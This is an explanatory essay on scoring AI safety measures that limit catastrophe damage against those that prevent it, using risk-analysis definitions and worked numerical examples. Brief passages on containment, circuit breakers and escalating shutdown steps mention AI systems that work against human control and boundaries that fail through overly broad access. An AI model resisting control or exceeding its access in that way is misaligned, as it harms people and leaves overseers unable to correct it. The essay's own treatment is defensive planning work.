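# How to score AI safety measures that limit the damage of a catastrophe but not its likelihood

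## What is a damage-limiting measure, and how is risk measured?

AI safety measures can lower the risk of a catastrophe in two ways. A preventive measure lowers the probability that a harmful event starts, while a damage-limiting measure lowers the harm once the event has started. For example, a developer that trains its AI model to refuse to help design a virus for an attack makes such an attack less likely. A health ministry that stockpiles vaccines and antiviral drugs leaves the chance of an attack roughly where it was, but fewer people die if the attack comes.

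Anyone who estimates catastrophic risk has to decide how much credit each of these measures deserves. The stockpile gets no credit if they estimate the chance of an attack, but it could rank as high as the refusals, or higher, if they estimate expected deaths.

The standard term "risk mitigation" covers measures that limit damage as well as those that make harm less likely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses it for any measure that reduces the likelihood or the severity of harm. This usage follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many international product-safety standards are based on. It excludes arrangements that only move a loss from one party to another, such as insurance payouts, which don't reduce the number of deaths.

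Both kinds are worth having because prevention sometimes fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement by AI researchers from several parts of the world, assumes that the most capable AI systems will cause some incidents even with safeguards. It treats incident response and resilience as especially important where prevention is difficult.

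Whether a measure counts as preventive depends on the event being considered, so an assessor has to name the event before classifying measures. Safety engineers often draw a "bow-tie" diagram, with the unwanted event as the knot, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Recovery controls* illustrates the right-hand side with a car on a busy motorway. Once the driver starts to lose control, anti-lock brakes help prevent a collision with other motorists, and an airbag makes a crash less deadly. Both limit damage if the event is the loss of control, but the brakes are preventive if the event is the crash.

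### Where damage-limiting measures act

The measures closest to the source of harm limit what an AI system can touch. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe containment as boundaries on a system's permissions, network access, tools, freedom to act without approval, and the use that people or other systems make of its outputs. A badly behaved system inside tight boundaries may do little harm. But the boundaries can fail without a dramatic escape, as when operators grant broad access because it is convenient, or when a person acts on dangerous information from a system that only produces text. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that an assessment of containment has to cover both what the system does directly and what it leads people to do.

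Shutdown and incident response are also damage-limiting measures. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to oversee, from cases where a system works against human control. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that people set up in advance and can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. For a system that resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating steps that officials authorise one at a time. In both cases, responders have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or they will face the same threat again.

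These responses also cause harm. The most drastic steps in Gruetzemacher's scheme involve shutting down critical infrastructure, such as power, that people need to stay alive, so the severity of an incident includes the damage from the response. Hardened infrastructure limits what a failing or hostile system can break and makes an emergency shutdown survivable. Gruetzemacher names food supply, medicine supply chains and backup power as priorities, and argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the country can cope with it.

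For cyberattacks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists divided networks that keep an infection from spreading, backup systems that keep essential services running, and offline copies from which an organisation can rebuild. It also describes how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Hardening a system helps less than it seems to when that system depends on an unhardened one.

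Public health preparedness acts even further from the AI model. The same report lists early detection networks, contact tracing, quarantine, and stocks of vaccines and antibiotics. None of these requires knowing anything about the model involved, or even whether there was one. This is an advantage because a stockpile against an engineered outbreak is also somewhat useful against a natural one.

The last place to act is recovery, which depends on whether enough people, knowledge, infrastructure and working institutions survive to rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this separately, as the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss given that a civilisation-scale catastrophe has happened. The preventive controls they consider can perform badly while this probability stays high, or the reverse.

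Here, containment means measures close to the system, including shutdown, and resilience means society's ability to withstand, absorb and recover from harm. Authors divide these categories differently, which matters when adding up credit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures by whether they help society to resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock. Under "resist" it lists the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which is prevention by the definitions above because it makes an attack harder to start.

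Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a finer sorting. They follow a chain from the development of an AI capability, through its spread and its harmful use, to an initial harm and then a wider impact. "Adaptation" is their word for everything that acts after the capability has spread. In one of their examples a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails and so break into the computers of an arms manufacturer. The company can:

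- make its employees' contact details hard to find, so that the criminal is less able to try (avoidance);
- train staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files, so that the attempt is less likely to succeed (defence);
- keep false documents on its servers, so that whatever the criminal steals is worth less to a buyer (remedy).

If we treat the attempt as the event, avoidance is preventive and the other two limit damage. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide the path to extinction in a similar way in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching global scale, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from reaching everyone. In their scheme, only prevention changes how often catastrophes begin. There is little evidence on how well any of these measures works for AI.

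### Three questions and a list of scenarios

To give credit for a lower severity, an assessor needs a definition of risk with severity in it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, supplied one that engineers and AI researchers still use. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each line of the answer has a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the complete list:

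$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

In this notation, a preventive measure lowers some of the *p*'s and a damage-limiting measure lowers some of the *x*'s, though people dispute how fundamental the difference is.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They ask for detailed paths from the source of danger to the final harm, with estimates of likelihood and damage along each path. They complain that published estimates mostly measure only what AI models can do. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge is an input to a risk model, but it doesn't by itself give a probability of harm or a number of deaths. A damage-limiting measure could save a great many lives without changing that score.

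No real list of scenarios is complete. Critics of early nuclear risk studies objected that the scenarios to worry about were the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that each line of the list stands for a category of similar scenarios, and that analysts can add an "other" category and give it a probability too. The evidence for that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This is reassuring for a technology with a long record, but much less so for AI, where the record is short and the systems keep changing. The "other" category also affects the choice of measures, because a safeguard against one known route to disaster does nothing about an unknown route, whereas backup power may help with both.

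### From the list to a curve, and from the curve to one number

The numbers in this example are invented for ease of calculation and are not estimates of the real risk from AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious AI incident over ten years. If one happens, there is a 90% chance that it kills 1,000 people, a 9% chance that it kills 100,000 and a 1% chance that it kills 10 million. Multiplying each of these chances by 10% gives the three kinds of incident ten-year probabilities of 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%.

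Kaplan and Garrick next order the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst. The chance of more than 100,000 deaths is 0.1%, because only the worst incident is that bad. The chance of more than 1,000 deaths is 0.1% plus 0.9%, or 1%. The chance of any deaths at all is 10%. Plotted against the number of deaths, these probabilities form a staircase that descends to the right. This is an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the loss is greater than any given level. Since each scenario stands for a range of similar ones, Kaplan and Garrick treat the staircase as an approximation to a smooth curve.

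According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, the nuclear industry began using such curves in the 1960s, and many other industries now use them to display and limit risk. They are called FN curves when the horizontal axis shows the number of deaths. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) also describes a risk by the chances that losses exceed different levels, and insists that the calculation include the extremes even when their probabilities look small.

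The curve can also shrink to a single number. Expected loss is the sum, over all scenarios, of probability times severity:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i x_i$$

In the example, this gives 90 + 900 + 10,000 = 10,990 expected deaths. This figure is an average over everything that might happen. No scenario on the list kills that number of people, and by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. About 91% of the figure comes from a scenario with a probability of one in a thousand.

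Expected loss is also the area under the exceedance curve. The staircase is 10% high for the first 1,000 deaths, 1% high for the next 99,000 and 0.1% high for the next 9.9 million, so its area is 100 + 990 + 9,900, which is again 10,990. A measure can therefore reduce the expected loss by lowering the curve or by making it end at a smaller number of deaths.

Kaplan and Garrick disliked defining risk as "probability times consequence" because the formula treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same whenever the products match. They preferred "probability *and* consequence". Paté-Cornell calls expected value a simple but insufficient definition, because a risk-averse decision maker gives extreme outcomes more weight than an average does. Other one-number summaries include the tail mean, which averages only the worst outcomes. Expected loss is still a natural place to start, since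 it is easy to calculate and falls whether a measure reduces the likelihood of a catastrophe or the damage it does.

### Measure A and measure B

We can add two measures to the example. Measure A is preventive. It cuts the chance of an incident from 10% to 5% but has no effect on an incident once it has started. Measure B is damage-limiting. It leaves the chance of an incident at 10% and cuts the death toll of the worst outcome from 10 million to 4.505 million.

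The odd figure makes the two measures reduce expected deaths by the same amount. Measure A prevents 5,495 expected deaths, half of the total. Measure B changes only a scenario with a probability of 0.1%, so to match measure A it has to save 5.495 million lives in that scenario, leaving 4.505 million deaths. A real damage-limiting measure would probably help in smaller incidents too. The example also assumes that both measures work exactly as described and that having measure B in place makes nobody more careless.

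| Outcome over ten years | No measure: probability | No measure: deaths | Measure A: probability | Measure A: deaths | Measure B: probability | Measure B: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 90% | 0 | 95% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Small incident | 9% | 1,000 | 4.5% | 1,000 | 9% | 1,000 |
| Large incident | 0.9% | 100,000 | 0.45% | 100,000 | 0.9% | 100,000 |
| Worst incident | 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 0.05% | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 4,505,000 |
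| **Expected deaths** | | **10,990** | | **5,495** | | **5,495** |

The exceedance curves look quite different:

| Probability of more than... | No measure | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 1,000 deaths | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100,000 deaths | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 4,505,000 deaths | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0% |
| 10,000,000 deaths | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Measure A lowers the whole staircase by half. Measure B leaves it alone up to 4.505 million deaths and removes everything beyond that point.

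Measures A and B tie whatever the chance of an incident is. If it is 2% or 30% instead of 10%, expected deaths change a great deal, but each measure still prevents half of them. The tie does depend on the share of incidents that turn out worst. If that share is 2% instead of 1%, with small incidents correspondingly rarer, measure B prevents 10,990 expected deaths and measure A about 10,495. If it is 0.5%, measure A prevents about 2,995 and measure B about 2,748. This share also has the least evidence behind it of any of the numbers, since it describes the rarest event on the list.

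Kaplan and Garrick expressed such doubts with a family of risk curves, each with its own degree of confidence. They also recognized the difficulty that measures A and B present: two risk curves can clearly differ without either being the larger risk. Ranking them requires choosing a function that turns each curve into a score, which loses much of the information in the curve.

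## Is cutting severity different from cutting probability?

Measures A and B tie on expected deaths, but whether they reduce risk equally depends on how risk is defined, and risk analysts have never agreed on a definition. Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the word. The committee gave up after four years, and its final report suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly.

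A later committee of the same society considered a single agreed definition unrealistic. Its *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) instead lists seven short verbal definitions of risk and, separately, a set of ways to measure it. The committee wrote that none of these metrics is risk itself and that the right one depends on the situation. Depending on which metric is chosen, safety measure B gets anything from no credit to more credit than safety measure A.

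### How much credit each definition gives

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the oldest quantitative meaning of "risk" is the probability of an unwanted event. People often use the word this way, for example when they ask for the risk of an AI catastrophe and expect a percentage. If the unwanted event is a serious AI incident, measure A halves the risk and measure B leaves it unchanged.

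Expected loss came into risk analysis under the name "risk" with the Reactor Safety Study, a US report on nuclear power plants from 1975. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other. On this definition A and B tie. Aven and colleagues give a version of it that splits the calculation into three factors:

$$P(\text{hazard}) \times P(\text{exposure} \mid \text{hazard}) \times E[\text{damage} \mid \text{hazard and exposure}]$$

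The expected damage from an AI system could be written as the product of the chance that it misbehaves, the chance that it can then reach a power grid, and the average damage if it does. Prevention lowers the first factor, containment the second and resilience the third. Halving any factor halves the expected damage. Containment lowers a probability here, even though it limits damage once the misbehaviour has started.

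Expected disutility replaces the number of deaths with a measure of how bad the decision maker considers that number. Someone who thinks 10 million deaths are more than 100 times as bad as 100,000 gives extra weight to the worst incident, which favours measure B. Many analysts object that this mixes values into what should be a description, because two people with the same evidence would report different risks if they felt differently about large disasters.

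Other definitions avoid the mixing by not producing a score. An assessor can describe risk as a combination of probability and severity without saying how to combine them, or can report Kaplan and Garrick's full list of scenarios. The list shows the benefit of Measure B, because deaths in one scenario fall from 10 million to 4.505 million. It also shows the benefit of Measure A, which lowers three probabilities, but neither definition provides a way to tell which change is larger.

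Terje Aven, who led the glossary committee, moves further away from using a score. *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2010) defines risk as events, their consequences and the uncertainty about both. On this view, probabilities are only a tool for expressing the uncertainty, and they can hide how little an analyst knows. In Aven's hypothetical example, an analyst in the 1970s puts the chance that an offshore diver will develop health problems over the next 30 years at 1%. There were no strong signs of danger at the time, but many divers later became severely ill. Aven therefore wants analysts to report their background knowledge together with the probability.

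In Aven's framework, a damage-limiting measure can reduce vulnerability or improve resilience. Vulnerability is the consequences, and the uncertainty about them, given that a particular event has happened. Resilience concerns the same things for any event, including types nobody has thought of. A vaccine against one known virus lowers vulnerability to that virus, while a hospital system that copes well with any outbreak improves resilience. An analyst who works only from a list of known scenarios could easily undervalue measures that improve resilience. But Aven's definitions don't determine how much resilience is worth a given cut in the chance of an incident.

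### Is one number enough?

Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence" partly because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. They also objected that, with many scenarios, this definition reduces risk to the mean of the risk curve. They argued that the risk is the curve itself, and that a single number is "not a big enough concept" to communicate it.

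Kaplan and Garrick labelled the two ends of a risk curve "probability of any damage at all" and "maximum possible damage". In the running example, measure A moves only the first end and measure B only the second, but readers cannot infer either fact from the mean of 5,495 expected deaths.

Defenders of a single number have a good reply. *Determining overall risk* (2005), an article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, defends defining risk as expected harm because expected harms can be added. The overall risk of an action is the sum of the risks of each harm it could cause, and risks also add over time as long as the probabilities are worked out correctly. This helps anyone who has to compare a hundred possible measures under one budget.

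The second reply comes from decision theory. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, translate Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios into the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 set out conditions that consistent preferences should meet. Anyone whose choices meet the conditions ranks options as if by one number, the expected utility:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,u(x_i)$$

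Here *u* gives the value the decision maker places on each outcome. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that Kaplan and Garrick used the same expected utility near the end of their paper. But because the calculation discards so much of the curve, Kaplan and Garrick wondered whether it would be better to show people the curves for two designs and ask if the safer one was worth the extra money.

The two camps are mostly answering different questions. A curve describes a risk better than its mean does, but a government that can afford only one of A and B still has to rank them. Savage's result also supports expected deaths less than it might seem to. It requires a single ranking but leaves *u* open, so it does not establish that 10 million deaths are exactly 100 times as bad as 100,000. Borgonovo and colleagues also describe procedures that use more than one number, such as rejecting every option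 that fails a set of thresholds and then choosing the best of those left.

### A severity cut is a probability cut for something worse

Measure B leaves the chance of an AI incident at 10%, so it's tempting to say that it affects no probabilities. That is true only of the event "an incident happens". For other events the results are different:

| Event over ten years | No measure | Measure A | Measure B |
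|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| More than 1 million deaths | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| More than 5 million deaths | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0% |

If a catastrophe means more than 1 million deaths, measure A halves the chance of one and measure B doesn't reduce it. If it means more than 5 million, measure A still halves the chance, but measure B removes it. Each measure is the same in both rows and saves the same number of lives.

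Any measure that lowers the expected death toll also lowers the probability that deaths exceed at least one threshold. Suppose a measure cuts the death toll of some scenario from *x* to *y*. The scenario no longer exceeds thresholds between *y* and *x*, so the probability of exceeding each of them falls by the full probability of the scenario. The probability of exceeding a threshold below *y* or above *x* stays the same. Because the expected death toll is the area under the exceedance curve, a measure can't reduce it without lowering the curve somewhere.

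A cut in probability can also be described as a cut in severity, because preventing an incident is the extreme case of limiting its damage. Measure A prevents half of all incidents, which is the same as reducing the death toll of that half to zero.

Measure B jumps from no credit to full credit partly because the worst incident in the example kills exactly 10 million people. Suppose instead that it could kill any number up to 20 million, with all numbers equally likely, and that measure B cuts each toll by about 55%. The two measures still tie on expected deaths. Measure B now reduces the chance of more than 1 million deaths by about 6% and the chance of more than 5 million by about 41%, while measure A halves both. For thresholds above about 5.8 million deaths, B reduces the chance by more than A does. So real measures will usually get partial credit, but the amount still depends heavily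 on the threshold.

This matters whenever someone fixes a threshold in advance, as some laws do. A person who reports only the chance of more than 1 million deaths would give the original measure B a score of zero, although it saves 5.495 million lives in the worst incident. The zero is correct for that threshold, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the measure does nothing about catastrophic risk.

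### Moving the knot of the bow-tie

The bow-tie diagram illustrates the same point. It places causes to the left of a central event and consequences to the right. Preventive measures are barriers on the left, and damage-limiting measures are barriers on the right. Kaplan drew much the same shape as two trees of scenarios, one leading into a "mid state" and one leading out of it.

Someone has to choose which event goes in the middle. Take an attack with a virus that a criminal designs with the help of an AI model. It runs from the criminal's first request, through the release of the virus, to an outbreak that may kill millions. Each of these could be the central event:

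| Measure | Central event: the criminal asks the model for help | Central event: release of the virus | Central event: the millionth death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help | Limits damage | Preventive | Preventive |
| Quarantine and vaccines | Limits damage | Limits damage | Preventive |
| Stores of food and tools for rebuilding | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |

Defining the catastrophe as a later event in the causal chain turns some damage-limiting measures into preventive ones, and defining it as an earlier event does the reverse, but neither changes what the measures do.

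Aven's main example, a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, Norway, allows a numerical check. In the simplified model, the chance of a gas leak in the period studied is 0.5%. The gas ignites immediately in 30% of leaks, which kills nobody outside the plant. If it doesn't ignite immediately, there is a 20% chance that it ignites later, causing either a fire that kills 5 people (40%) or an explosion that kills 10 (60%). Multiplying along each branch and adding the results gives 0.0056 expected deaths.

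Any one of three hypothetical measures would cut this plant's expected deaths to 0.0028. Better pipes would halve the chance of a leak, removing nearby sparks and flames would halve the chance of late ignition, and moving half of the neighbours away would halve the deaths in a fire or explosion. If the central event is the leak, only the pipes are preventive, but if it is the late fire or explosion, removing the sparks and flames is too. Only moving the neighbours leaves the chance of at least one death unchanged, at 0.07%.

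Some industries avoid arguments about which central event to use by reporting several. Probabilistic risk assessment of US nuclear plants has three levels, as Borgonovo and colleagues describe. The first estimates how often accidents damage the reactor core, the second how often radioactive material escapes, and the third how much harm it does to people and the environment. A stronger containment building lowers the second estimate but not the first. In a shorter conference version of their paper, they note that evaluations of space missions typically consider both loss of the mission and loss of the crew. An escape system that pulls the astronauts away from a failing rocket makes loss of the crew less likely, but not loss of the mission.

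An assessor who changes the central event partway through a calculation can count a measure twice. Suppose quarantine halves expected deaths by stopping half of all releases from growing into epidemics. The assessor can treat this as halving the probability of an epidemic or as halving the severity of a release, but both describe the same effect. Applying both reductions would give a quarter of the original expected deaths, when the true figure is half.

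### Three layers that multiply

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg apply this way of thinking to human extinction. All three of their layers (prevention, response and resilience) work by lowering a likelihood. The chance that a given risk causes extinction in some period is then

$$p = c \times g \times e$$

where *c* is the chance of a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that it becomes global if it happens, and *e* is the chance of extinction if it becomes global. Prevention lowers *c*, response lowers *g* and resilience lowers *e*. Severity doesn't appear as a separate quantity, because extinction is the only outcome that the formula is about. A response that saves 5 million people in a disaster that was never going to end humanity gets no credit here.

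Halving any of the three factors halves *p*. Suppose *c* is 20%, *g* is 10% and *e* is 1%, so *p* is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Cutting *c* to 10% brings *p* down to 1 in 10,000, and so does cutting *g* to 5% or *e* to 0.5%. The cut to *e* halves *p* even though it is only half a percentage point. Taking half a percentage point off *c* would reduce *p* by just 2.5%.

That is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tell planners to compare relative changes, not absolute ones, by working out how many times a given amount of money can halve each factor. A cut of 0.1 in *c* lowers *p* by 0.1 × *g* × *e*, which is very little when *g* and *e* are already small. The researchers expect halving to be hard for a factor close to 100%. For example, a large asteroid that causes a catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one, so they would spend nothing on lowering *g* and put the money into deflecting asteroids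 and securing food production.

When every layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk and the budget is large, they recommend spending on all three layers because each has diminishing returns. Planners do the cheap and effective things in a layer first, so each further halving costs more. Suppose the first halving of *g* costs $1 million and each further one costs twice as much as the last, while the first halving of *c* costs $3 million and the first halving of *e* costs $5 million. With $3 million, the best plan is to spend everything on response, which buys two halvings of *g* and cuts *p* to a quarter. With $15 million, spending only on response would buy four halvings and cut *p* to 1/16 of its original value. Spending the same $15 million on three halvings of *g*, one of *c* and one of *e* would cut *p* to 1/32.

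The paper states two limits. Its rule divides money between the layers for one risk, or one fixed group of risks, but does not cover how to divide it between different risks. The paper also leaves out interactions between layers and between risks. In its example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment, so that a stronger response weakens resilience. The same restrictions might also hinder a malicious group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an older case, the *Titanic*, from which engineers learned that better early barriers help little if people then neglect later ones, such as lifeboats.

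The second limit is more serious. The formula still holds, because *g* and *e* are conditional probabilities and the product is correct whether or not the layers affect each other. But the halving rule also requires the other two factors to stay the same when one changes. Suppose a preventive measure halves *c* by stopping only catastrophes that would never have become global. A larger share of the remaining catastrophes become global, so *g* doubles and *p* doesn't change.

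Measure A has the same weakness. It halves expected deaths because the example assumes that it stops small, large and worst incidents in equal proportion. If it reached the same 5% by stopping only small incidents, it would prevent 50 expected deaths instead of 5,495. A percentage for how many incidents a measure prevents is therefore not enough to give it credit. An assessor also needs to know which incidents they are. (Failures that break several layers at once cause further trouble for this kind of multiplication.)

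### What is left of the distinction

Even if the two kinds of measure can always be translated into each other, it's useful to keep separate names for them because they differ in practice, starting with who has to act. An AI company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't order a quarantine or run a national vaccine stockpile. Whether a measure should get credit therefore depends on whose risk the estimate describes. A forecast of worldwide deaths from AI should include the stockpile, but an assessment of how carefully one company behaves probably shouldn't, because the company would then look safer whenever a government spent more on public health.

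Prevention has to be in place before the event, whereas some of the response can come after people see the first damage. How much this helps depends on how fast the disaster unfolds. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that an epidemic gives people many chances to intervene, while an asteroid is a global disaster from the moment it lands, so anything that limits its damage has to be ready in advance.

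The credit for recovery also depends on how long the assessor counts harm. In *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, Logan, Aven and colleagues separate the period in which events can happen from the period after each event in which harm counts. They illustrate the period after an event with Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017. The death toll is disputed, but one set of figures they use shows 534 excess deaths after one month and 1,654 after six, as failing infrastructure and other disruption continued to cause deaths. An assessor who stopped counting after a month would miss about two thirds of those deaths and would give no credit to a measure that restored power in the second month.

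Nobody can quickly confirm that measure A works by waiting. A decade without an incident has a probability of 95% if the measure works and 90% if it does nothing, so it would provide almost no evidence either way. Measure B is even harder to confirm by waiting, because it makes a difference only in an incident that has a 0.1% chance of happening in that time. For both measures, the assessor has to rely on tests of the parts, on smaller incidents and on experience from elsewhere.

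Tests of damage-limiting measures can miss harm that the measures themselves cause. Before car makers widely introduced airbags around 1990, engineers tested them in laboratory crashes with dummies of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and engineers reduced these only by studying real accidents. Learning this way is unacceptable for AI catastrophes because it would require many of them to happen.

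An analyst can also get the size of the event wrong. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes an electrical fault in 2008 at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, that released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis, and engineers had to change the protection afterwards. Aven also reports that when engineers updated the first assessment of the gas plant with the details of the real design, the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths rose by a factor of 56.

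Ordinary epidemics and storms test hospital systems and backup power supplies, and much of what people learn from them would still apply if an AI system had caused the emergency. This is an advantage of resilience, because evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests may not carry over to the next model or to a rival company's.

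## What does an expected-loss score hide?

Measures A and B both leave 5,495 expected deaths. That score doesn't show that A halves the whole exceedance curve while B removes only its far end.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, retell an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One environmental problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, a second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. All three have an expected loss of 200 lives. Sunstein would deal with the one-in-a-million problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200. People who disagree with him would still want to know which of the three problems they faced.

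### Separate averages for separate ranges

The systems engineer Yacov Haimes is a prominent critic of relying on a single average. *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value* (Haimes, 1992) shares Kaplan and Garrick's objection that an average treats rare disasters and frequent nuisances alike, and adds that managers care about the case in front of them, not the average outcome of all similar cases. *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems* (Haimes, 2006) gives an investment example: a 1-in-10 chance of $1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 million are both worth $100 on average, but no investor would treat them as equal.

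Haimes and several co-authors therefore developed the partitioned multiobjective risk method. Leach and Haimes (1987), in *Multiobjective Risk-Impact Analysis Method*, present it as a way to stop frequent, less harmful events from merging with catastrophic ones. The analyst divides the possible losses into ranges and calculates a separate average for each. According to Mitsiopoulos and Haimes (1989), in *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events*, there are typically three ranges, which run from likely outcomes with little damage to rare outcomes with great damage. If *p*(*x*) is the probability density of a loss *X*, the average for the range from *a* to *b* is

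$$E[X \mid a < X \le b] = \frac{\int_a^b x\,p(x)\,dx}{\int_a^b p(x)\,dx}$$

Haimes uses a conditional expectation, which is the average loss given that the loss falls in a given range. He also keeps the ordinary expected loss and plots the cost of each policy against both. A decision maker can then see what extra spending achieves on average and in the rare cases.

We can apply the method to measures A and B by ordering the outcomes from best to worst and cutting them at the worst 1% and the worst 0.1%. The entries are average deaths within each range:

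| Range of outcomes | No measure | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 99% | 91 | 40 | 91 |
| Next 0.9% | 100,000 | 45,000 | 100,000 |
| Worst 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 5,050,000 | 4,505,000 |
| **All outcomes** | **10,990** | **5,495** | **5,495** |

Measure B's whole benefit is in the worst 0.1%, while measure A cuts the average in every range by about half.

*Risk Analysis for Dam Safety Evaluation* (Stedinger, Heath and Thompson, 1996) tests the method on a hypothetical dam and finds it unsatisfactory. The paper compares the existing dam with a higher one that also has a wider spillway, the channel that lets excess water out. The rebuilt dam would fail in about 1 year in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, but a failure would cause $100 million of damage instead of $70 million. Expected damage is almost the same, at $480,800 a year for the existing dam and $484,100 for the rebuilt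 one.

The method ranks these two dams differently depending on where the rare range begins. In the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes, average damage is $70 million for the existing dam and $23 million for the rebuilt one. In the worst 1 in 100,000, the existing dam's average is still $70 million, but the rebuilt dam's is $100 million. Stedinger and colleagues thought this reversal was enough to question the method. They also objected that when analysts revise a probability, they change which floods fall into each range, so the averages before and after the revision describe different events. A range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 also still combines very different floods.

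Stedinger and colleagues preferred to fix a level of damage *x* and calculate how much of the expected loss comes from events above it:

$$C^*(x) = \int_x^\infty s\,dF(s)$$

Here *F*(*s*) is the probability that the loss is at most *s*. In the running example, incidents with more than 100,000 deaths contribute 10,000 expected deaths with no measure, 5,000 with measure A and 4,505 with measure B. These figures are easier to use than conditional averages because each is part of the total expected deaths.

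In a more detailed simulation, based on a dam in the northeastern United States, raising the dam by 10 feet cut the yearly chance of failure from 2.3 in 100,000 to 0.16 in 100,000. Expected deaths stayed at 1.47 a year, because nearly all of them came from ordinary floods that killed one or two people. A failure would kill about 20 people if the flood warning also failed, so failures contributed less than 0.001 deaths a year even before the dam was raised. If every death counts the same, the expected-loss score correctly shows almost no benefit from raising the dam.

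In the running example, unlike at this dam, the worst incident accounts for 91% of expected deaths. A measure that acts only on the worst cases could be nearly worthless for a risk like the dam's but very valuable for one like the running example's.

### Estimating the rare losses

The calculations so far take the probabilities as known. In practice the probabilities of the largest losses are the hardest to estimate, especially when the distribution has a heavy tail (also called a fat tail). Definitions vary, but the standard example is a power law, where the chance of a loss greater than *x* is

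$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^a$$

for every *x* above some minimum loss *m*. If *a* is 1, a loss ten times as large is one tenth as likely. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail, and if *a* is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite unless something limits how large a loss can get.

When losses have a heavy tail, the average of past losses can be a very poor guide to the expected loss. Suppose researchers could observe 500 separate decades, each with the probabilities of the running example. There is a 61% chance that none of them includes the worst incident. The average would then be around 990 deaths per decade, less than a tenth of the expected loss of 10,990. There is a 30% chance that the worst incident happens exactly once, and the average would then be around 21,000, nearly twice the expected loss.

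In the 61% of cases where the worst incident never happens, measure B would look useless because it only acts on that incident, while measure A would appear to save about 495 lives per decade. Researchers in those cases would choose measure A, even though both measures prevent the same number of expected deaths.

Extrapolating from smaller events helps only if the analyst picks the right curve. Stedinger and colleagues ran their simulation of the northeastern dam with two rainfall distributions. Under both, the heaviest day's rain is 2 inches in a 2-year storm and 6 inches in a 100-year storm. But a one-in-a-million-year storm brings 24 inches under one and more than 50 under the other. Switching to the heavier tail made the estimated chance that the existing dam would fail about nine times as high, at 21 in 100,000 a year. Expected deaths hardly changed, since they came from ordinary floods.

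If rare events dominate the expected loss, the same kind of doubt can decide between a preventive measure and a damage-limiting one. Suppose that every AI incident kills at least 1,000 people, that death tolls follow a power law, and that no incident can kill more than 8 billion. One analyst thinks that *a* is 1.2 and another thinks that it is 1.05. They are considering two measures, one that halves the chance of an incident and one that caps its death toll at 100,000:

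| Per incident without either measure | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 10,000 deaths | 6.3% | 8.9% |
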